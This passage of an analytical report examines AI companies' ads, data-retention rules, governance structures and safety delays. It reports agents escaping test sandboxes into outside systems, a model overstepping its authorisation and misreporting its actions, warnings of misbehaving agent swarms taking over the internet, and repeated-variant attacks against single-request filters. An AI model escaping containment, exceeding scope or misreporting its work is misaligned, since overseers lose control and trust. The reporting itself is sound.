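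So far there is no good evidence that OpenAI has broken its advertising principles. It said in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, but outsiders can't check those measures. Samantha Jacobson, who runs its advertising partnerships, has said the company would protect trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* mentions similar pledges from Facebook and Google, and suggests judging OpenAI's when the revenue target becomes harder to meet.

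### Keeping Claude free of ads

On 4 February 2026, five days before ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic pledged to keep them out of Claude. It ruled out both sponsored links beside conversations and paid influence on Claude's answers. That Sunday it ran a Super Bowl commercial with the message that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude. In the campaign, people asked a chatbot for personal advice, and it interrupted its answer to recommend a product.

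Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and said that it sold an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He had a point about the campaign, since OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from answers and the chatbots played by its actors mixed the two. His better argument is that OpenAI offers free access to far more people than Anthropic does, and that ads help to pay for it. A student with no money may reasonably prefer a good chatbot with ads to a worse one without them. But people who can't afford a subscription then have to give up some privacy or accept fewer free messages.

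According to The Stanford Daily, Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that Anthropic had decided against ads partly because people tell chatbots things "much more personal" than anything they would put on Instagram. The personal nature of these conversations is a good reason to avoid ads, but also a good reason not to train on them by default, which Anthropic had started doing five months before the pledge.

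The pledge is a real constraint. It removes one motive for building profiles of users, and anyone can open Claude and see whether Anthropic has kept it. But it costs the company very little at present. The $2.5 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI expects in 2026 would be less than 4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic would earn only a fraction of that amount, because Claude has far fewer free users than ChatGPT. It makes most of its money from businesses, which would not want ads in their employees' software.

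The pledge is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if ads were worth a sacrifice, and a firm that cared only about profit might well have made it too. It also gave the company something to advertise. The pledge would be more impressive if Claude gained hundreds of millions of free users and Anthropic still refused to show them ads. Anthropic left itself room to change its mind, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

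### Better terms for companies

Businesses have had better privacy terms than consumers throughout. Anthropic exempted business customers from its 2025 change, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in. The table compares what the two companies offer by default.

| Customer | Training on chats | Ads | How long the developer keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes | Some indefinitely, as of May 2025 |
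| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Some indefinitely, as of May 2025 |
| Businesses using OpenAI | No, unless they opt in | No | Qualifying customers choose; some can choose zero |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Five years, or 30 days after opting out |
| Businesses using Claude | No | No | Some can choose zero, with limits on the newest models |

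King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers get privacy by default, but some paying customers don't get it. A ChatGPT subscription removes the ads but leaves training switched on. When Anthropic changed its terms, Claude Max subscribers, who paid at least $100 a month, saw the same pop-up as free users.

Bargaining power explains the pattern better. A bank's lawyers read the terms, and the bank can take a large contract to a rival if it dislikes what they find. It must also protect its own customers' information by law, so it may be unable to buy without strong guarantees. Small firms benefit from terms that developers wrote with banks in mind. An individual subscriber has no such leverage, and she would find much the same default at every large American developer.

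The difference extends to court orders. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said that the order didn't affect its enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose data it had agreed not to keep and so couldn't hand over.

### When safety monitoring needs the data

Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer processes a prompt, returns an answer and keeps neither. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and said it would store all prompts and answers for 30 days.

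Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A filter that looks at one request at a time can't detect the campaign, but someone with a month of records could see it easily. Anthropic says that espionage and extortion by hackers also tend to show up only in larger patterns.

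Anthropic limited its use of the stored data and would not train models on it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Automated systems would check the data. A small group of approved staff could read a conversation only in circumstances such as an automated warning, and each reading would leave a record. But the rule overrode agreements that customers had already negotiated, and customers could not use the new models without accepting it. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

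Both sides of this dispute were protecting third parties. Monitoring may stop a criminal from using Claude to attack a hospital, but the patients of a hospital that uses Claude never agreed to let an AI company store their records for a month. Stored data can also leak. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that hackers or dishonest employees might get hold of users' personal information.

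Customers objected to Anthropic's rule, and rivals had not adopted it. On 19 August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention to eligible businesses on its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that would look for patterns of misuse across requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without exposing what the customer had written. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* called Anthropic's rule a "big unforced error".

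Less than three months after imposing the rule, Anthropic retreated from it by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which automated monitoring continues but the records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models for their own internal applications with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day retention minimum was still the default in late November 2026, and the company could withdraw the temporary exemption, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

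Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz lists it as one of several reasons revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the slowdown was due to retention. Still, the episode supports the suspicion that customers will not give up much for precautions that mainly protect other people. Anthropic asked them to accept less confidentiality so that it could catch attackers, and enough refused that it changed the terms.

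Competition led Anthropic to accept weaker monitoring of some customers, but it also pushed both companies to look for ways to detect misuse without holding customers' data. If either company's system works, safety and privacy will conflict less than they seemed to in June. It is still unclear whether the systems work. Anthropic says its own is as good as any at preventing misuse, but it has only begun to introduce it. The weaker monitoring in the meantime is probably a modest risk, since a well-known bank's internal software is a less likely source of attacks than an anonymous account.

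In this dispute the pursuit of revenue favoured privacy, because the customers who wanted it could take their money elsewhere, whereas with consumers it had favoured collecting more data. Consumers had also complained about the 2025 change. According to press reports at the time, they had until 28 September to accept the new terms. Anthropic moved the deadline by ten days but kept the five-year rule.

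## Whether company structures can protect a mission

Anthropic's business customers got it to relax its data rules because they could take their money elsewhere. The public doesn't have that leverage over AI developers, so Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to use their legal forms, boards and shares to give the public interest some power inside the company. These are harder to change than a policy on a website, but they protect the mission only if someone with the power to block a decision is willing to use it.

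### What Delaware law requires

Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The charter of such a company names a public benefit that directors must balance with the interests of shareholders and others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

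The statute does not say how much weight each interest should get. It protects directors from liability if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a full report on a new model, accept a small chance of disaster and release it for $5 billion in revenue. A shareholder who sued them for betraying the mission would probably lose, because sensible people could have made the same choice. If the directors had instead held the model back, a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would probably lose too. The law permits directors to sacrifice profit but hardly ever compels them to. Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director "interested", so a founder with $20 billion in stock can vote on whether to delay a product.

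Few people can bring such a case. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a shareholder or group of shareholders needs 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund could easily buy. But someone harmed by Claude can't use this law unless they own enough shares. The law also doesn't require an independent audit. The company sets its own standards for serving its mission and reports its progress at least every two years. Courts have decided so few cases that Etsy, the online craft marketplace, cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation in 2017.

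The legal form matters more when someone wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. The directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that the directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to get the highest reasonable price in a sale. They can therefore resist the takeovers that Hart and Zingales blame for "amoral drift".

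Public benefit corporation status also lets directors say openly that they are putting other interests ahead of profit, without having to present the decision as a plan to make money. Directors of ordinary corporations can delay a product by saying that caution pays in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. But in 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the men who controlled Craigslist after they openly put the website's community ahead of its investors' returns.

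### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has added two further protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects part of the board, and a single founders' share gives the company's seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. The company has five classes of shares in total.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
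| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires |

The trust alone elects three of the board's seven directors, and the ordinary shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but Boston 25 News reports that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Accounts that give the trust four of the seven seats omit this condition. A Reuters report in The Standard notes that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which Nasdaq allows because it exempts "controlled companies" from its rule that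 such committees be independent.

In 2023 Anthropic's founders seemed to be giving up more control. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* found it remarkable that they were "ceding control of their corporate board" to outside experts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, said the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. As the share sale approached, the founders took some control back. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founders' share in the first. Anthropic added it in a later draft, with no expiry date, and told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

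Each founder gets one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. The share disappears once most of the founders have left. The trust then gains power, and the directors move to staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for a hostile bidder to replace the whole board at once.

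Even before the listing, the trust had less power than its four seats suggested. It had filled only three of them in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left the board evenly split between the trust's directors and the others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The trustees choose their own successors under an agreement that Anthropic has not published. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined them in October 2026. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for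 AI safety. If so, the trustees may have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them when a model is dangerous.

The founders can also end the trust if they have enough support. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could do it, according to Fortune (2026). The most specific account of the present rule is NPR's, which says that all seven founders must consent and a majority of the voting shareholders must approve. If the founders' share counts in that vote, its 50.1% makes the second condition almost meaningless. If it doesn't, the founders need allies. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, their own Class A shares carry 1.6% of the total vote each, which together is about 22% of the vote without the founders' share. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, which suggests that they do need allies. On either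 reading, a single founder who sides with the trustees can prevent the others from ending the trust.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to test a new model for six months before releasing it, and the founders want to release it next week.

The trustees can't order the delay or dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that they can't dismiss him, and the prospectus gives them no such power. They have to work through the board, by persuading the three directors they elect or replacing them with people who agree. The founders can presumably count on the three directors they elect, which leaves the decision to the seventh director.

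If she sides with the founders, the company releases the model. The trustees can't remove her without the nominating committee, so they can do little more than object in public. Gadinis refers to this difficulty when he says that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

If she sides with the trustees, the board votes four to three for the delay, and it can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the vote. The founders' remaining option is to end the trust by shareholder vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to wait a couple of months for more tests, founders and employees might "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". A shareholder vote takes time to arrange, so a month's delay might be over before the founders could hold one, but six months would give them plenty of time. The structure therefore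 protects short delays better than long ones, which the founders would most want to avoid.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which gives them less financial reason to fight the delay. Each kept about 238 million shares after the sale, worth about $20 billion. If the delay lowered the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, but only about $400 million of the money they meant to keep. Founders who believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads will still object to a long delay, even if they plan to give away all their money. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but the fund could not vote those shares in a dispute over the delay.

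No one yet knows whether the trustees would hold their position in a real dispute. Gadinis notes that they and the founders agreed when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and that the company believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time.

### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's first structure gave the board responsible for its mission much more power than Anthropic's trustees have. When OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled both organizations. Its directors had no duty to make money for investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

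On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable equity in the company, signed a letter threatening to leave. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says that the dismissal seemed likely to destroy a valuation of more than $80 billion. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

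An independent review blamed the episode on a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and did not find that they had fallen out over product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence that profit won out over safety. It does show that a board with full legal power over its chief executive can still lose if the staff would rather leave with him.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, thought it could. She had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, and said the company wanted stability. Its trustees can't dismiss anyone, and the directors they elect have to consider shareholders as well as the mission, so a sudden dismissal is less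 likely. Anthropic is more stable than OpenAI was because the people responsible for protecting its mission have less power. Its staff also have a lot to lose, since NPR puts their combined equity at about $232 billion.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge. On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, without the old limit on what investors could earn. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares, Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

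The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors.
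- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

On paper, the second condition is stricter than anything that binds Anthropic's directors, who are allowed to weigh safety against returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation and suggested it might put off some investors. But OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter goes further than Anthropic's on safety.

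The rule's weakness is who applies it. When the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The directors also decide what counts as a safety question and what the mission requires. A director who believes the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead can approve a risky release while considering only the mission. According to CNA, OpenAI scrapped a planned release in September 2026 amid security concerns, but a company without the clause might have done the same.

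Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and his colleagues had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. The recapitalisation went ahead that October, and OpenAI Group was still a public benefit corporation in September 2026. Donors generally struggle to enforce a charity's purpose, which is mainly the job of attorneys general. Attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and they can renegotiate agreements. One person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change their agreement because the company's structure was lowering the price investors would pay for its shares.

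### The ice-cream maker's independent board

The same Fortune article reports on a 2026 paper that compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, the sale agreement set up an independent board to protect its social mission, but Unilever controlled the finances and chose the chief executive. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the following year, and sales continued. The independent board sued and settled, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza. The board later said that Unilever had removed the chief executive for supporting the mission.

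The board had rights that Unilever could not simply cancel, but it did not run the business, so the two sides fought for years and neither could settle the matter. The paper considers Anthropic the better model because its investors have the power to end the trust, not because the company has resolved the conflict between its mission and its investors. A vote can end a hopeless quarrel in the open, but trustees who know that a vote could abolish them may be more cautious about which disputes they pursue.

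### Companies with no separate guardian

Google and Meta have no structure comparable to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a little over half the votes in Google's parent company through shares with ten votes each. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the leaders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had spent years asking for a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling powerful AI, and that Google had refused. The promise "Don't be evil" in Google's 2004 prospectus was much weaker than such a structure because it was not legally binding. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

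Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. Some outside shareholders wanted more caution than he did. Activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

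xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. It is now part of SpaceX, where he holds most of the power. Delaware's default rules also let a company drop the status, if the board and a majority of the voting shares agree. The legal form therefore lasts only as long as the people in control want to keep it, unless the charter sets a higher bar.

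### Stakeholder pledges outside AI

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American lobby group, promising to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, reports that when the signatories' companies were asked who had approved the statement, 47 of the 48 that answered had not put it to a board vote. A chief executive would normally consult the board before changing the company's purpose, so the signatories probably didn't expect the statement to change much.

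The two researchers later read the governance documents of more than 100 of these companies for *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022). Most of the companies had done nothing to improve the standing of stakeholders. When shareholders asked what the statement meant for the company, most of those that replied said it required no changes.

These companies are a poor comparison for Anthropic because their promise didn't change anyone's powers or duties. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote with Kobi Kastiel, is more relevant. Many American states explicitly allow directors to consider workers and communities when they sell a company. In more than 100 sales to private equity firms under such laws, directors won gains for shareholders and often for executives, but seldom negotiated any protection for workers who might lose their jobs.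 Permission to consider workers and communities did little to help them, because directors had no strong reason to use it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation are required, not just permitted, to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, and some presumably joined because of the mission. It is hard to tell how much difference this makes from the few publicly traded companies of this kind, which include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva. Warby Parker's stated public benefit is access to products that promote vision, so selling glasses serves both its mission and its business. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

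The French food company Danone faced something closer to that test. In June 2020 its shareholders voted almost unanimously to adopt a French legal status for companies with a mission. The shares then did badly, activist investors campaigned against the chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, and the board removed him the following March. Danone kept the status, but it had not protected Faber, who had championed it. Anthropic's outside investors have no such power over Amodei.

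### Which threats the structures meet

The table sets each company's defences against four sources of pressure on a mission.

| Company | Outside shareholders | Founders | Staff with equity | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong: they can't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors | Limited: the trustees need the seventh director's vote | Weak: staff can leave, or help to end the trust | Weak |
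| OpenAI | Strong: the foundation appoints the board | Strong on paper, but the two boards overlapped heavily | Weak, as 2023 showed | Weak |
| Google and Meta | Strong: the founders outvote them | None | Weak | Some: other businesses can pay for AI |
| SpaceXAI | Strong: Musk controls its parent | None | Weak | Some: its parent has other businesses |

All of these companies are well defended against the shareholders who most worried critics of the Anthropic listing, but their defences against their founders differ much more. OpenAI's foundation could legally remove Altman tomorrow, whereas Anthropic's trustees could remove Amodei only by winning over the seventh director. In both companies, though, staff could seriously harm the company by leaving in response to a dismissal. No share class can prevent them from leaving, and the more their equity is worth, the more they stand to lose when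 a board puts caution first.

Competition is even harder for a company's structure to deal with, because a board that decides to wait can't make its rivals do the same. If the trustees won the imagined dispute, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing power while another developer released a similar model. The trustees might foresee this and agree with the founders that waiting would only help a less careful company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives them one way to resist, by refusing to approve a report that uses rivals' equally dangerous models as an excuse. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

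## When developers gave up speed or revenue

There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trustees forcing a delay on its founders. Executives made the known decisions to hold back, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each cited some of theirs as evidence that they take safety or principle seriously. But a company can have several reasons for the same delay. It may want to protect the public, avoid a lawsuit or fix a product that doesn't work yet, or it may be waiting because no rival is close enough to take advantage.

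### Restricting Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with extra safeguards against high-risk cyber, biological and chemical requests. NPR reports that Mythos itself is still open only to selected partners.

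The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and still can't get one without the safeguards. Amodei has claimed that by holding Mythos back Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, repeats the remark from Reuters. If the lead was four months, nine weeks would be about half of it.

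Delaying a release hurts a developer less than delaying research, though. The delay gave rivals nine more weeks to match what Anthropic was selling, but Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, including to help build its successors.

Self-interest could also explain much of the restriction. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals, the victims would have blamed Anthropic. The company had been short of computing power a few months earlier, so it might have struggled to serve a demanding new model to everyone. The announcement also brought a lot of publicity. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, points out that Anthropic's leaders felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

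None of this shows that the restriction was insincere. A company that cared only about profit would probably also have held Mythos back for a while. But it would have had less reason to keep the newest version from most paying customers, as Anthropic did in November when it offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. According to Freedom Bunker, a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day despite the restriction.

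### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic had worked with the American military for more than a year before it fell out with the Pentagon. In November 2024 it made Claude available to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a contractor whose software the armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Claude became the first frontier model the government allowed on its classified networks, according to Fudan University.

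Anthropic's limits on this work barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans at home or building it into fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and threatened to blacklist the company if it refused. Anthropic refused, negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The breach was never total, since Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic and five other companies that September.

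The contract was a small sacrifice. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so even the full $200 million would have been little more than 4% of it. The designation was a much bigger threat, because companies that sell to the Pentagon, including many large American ones, might have had to stop using Claude in that work.

Anthropic did well after the refusal. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days that followed. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, though most of that growth surely had other causes. The refusal probably helped keep staff too. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR that many of them joined because "safety was the guiding light". But Anthropic could not have counted on any of this when it refused,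 and it knew what the government was threatening.

No law required Anthropic to refuse, since the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves, and a fatal mistake would have damaged the company's reputation, so self-interest may explain that limit. It doesn't explain the limit on surveillance, because a model could spy on millions of Americans without error and satisfy the customer. The harm would fall on people outside the contract, and Anthropic risked a good deal of business to protect them.

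The two limits are narrow, and leave the military free to use Claude for spying on foreigners and for weapons that fire only when a human approves. Kreps asks of the partnership with Palantir, "What part of that is AI for humanity?" Anthropic could answer, as Amodei believes, that democracies need good AI for their defence, but defending democracies is a different ideal from putting humanity first.

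In the same month, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was willing to defy its own government over a contract, but not to promise to pause for safety while its rivals carried on. One difference is that a developer that loses a customer loses a roughly fixed amount of revenue, whereas one that pauses falls further behind every week that its rivals keep working. Another is that the refusal kept Claude out of the uses Anthropic objected to, regardless of what other developers did. Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

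### OpenAI's pauses and Meta's delay

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were testing escaped their isolated environments and reached outside systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, and decided not to resume training one of them. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

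Idle computers are expensive, although OpenAI could presumably use some of them to serve customers while training was stopped. OpenAI set no end date for the second pause. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but outsiders had no way to tell what would be enough.

Commercial self-interest could easily explain the pauses. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, angry governments and the loss of customers' trust, so any competent company would stop and find out what went wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done, according to Hindustan Times. These are safety failures, but they also matter commercially, because a bank that asks an agent to tidy its records doesn't want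 it to get into the payroll.

OpenAI still had new models to sell. It had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September, and it released another model on 22 September. When Anthropic's prospectus came out in late October, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to Astra 6.2. OpenAI seems to have skipped a version, and it probably lost some sales as a result but stayed at the frontier.

Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale. He said in September that safety was the reason the company would not go public in 2026, and that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Yeni Safak gives a more ordinary reason, that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both reasons could be true, but the second alone would have been enough to justify the delay.

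Meta's case has the least evidence behind it. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it supported his argument that companies can look after safety on their own. Meta also had something else to show investors. Hindustan Times reports that enthusiasm for its Muse personal assistant helped technology shares recover that month. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so its delay may be an exception to the idea that only leaders hold back, but it is weak evidence without knowing how long Meta waited and what it fixed.

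Anthropic also paused some of its training over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

### What Amodei promised to do alone

Amodei proposed something like this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He said models were now "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce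 the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever anyone else did, but the other two depended on rivals and governments.

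The evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure that no other laboratory had, but points out that letting others watch is different from slowing down.

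Amodei had a legal reason for part of the condition. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break American antitrust law, so he wanted the government to grant an exemption before companies discussed how fast to go. But a company can slow its own work without an exemption.

Mowshowitz thinks even the unconditional promise did not entirely survive "contact with reality", because developers protect their trade secrets by giving evaluators less access than their own employees have. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report on the company's pace for a similar reason. But it still let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion less than three weeks before the largest share sale in history, when a company that disliked scrutiny could have found a reason to wait until December.

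### How the others answered

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

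Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. These releases were consistent with Hassabis's support, because Amodei had asked developers to slow down together and they had not agreed to do so. Every company could endorse the plan without slowing down. Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel. He had no intention of joining a slowdown, but at least he didn't endorse one.

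Statements from the US and Chinese governments made the later steps look unlikely. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win investors over before the companies listed. If so, they worked badly at first. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less.

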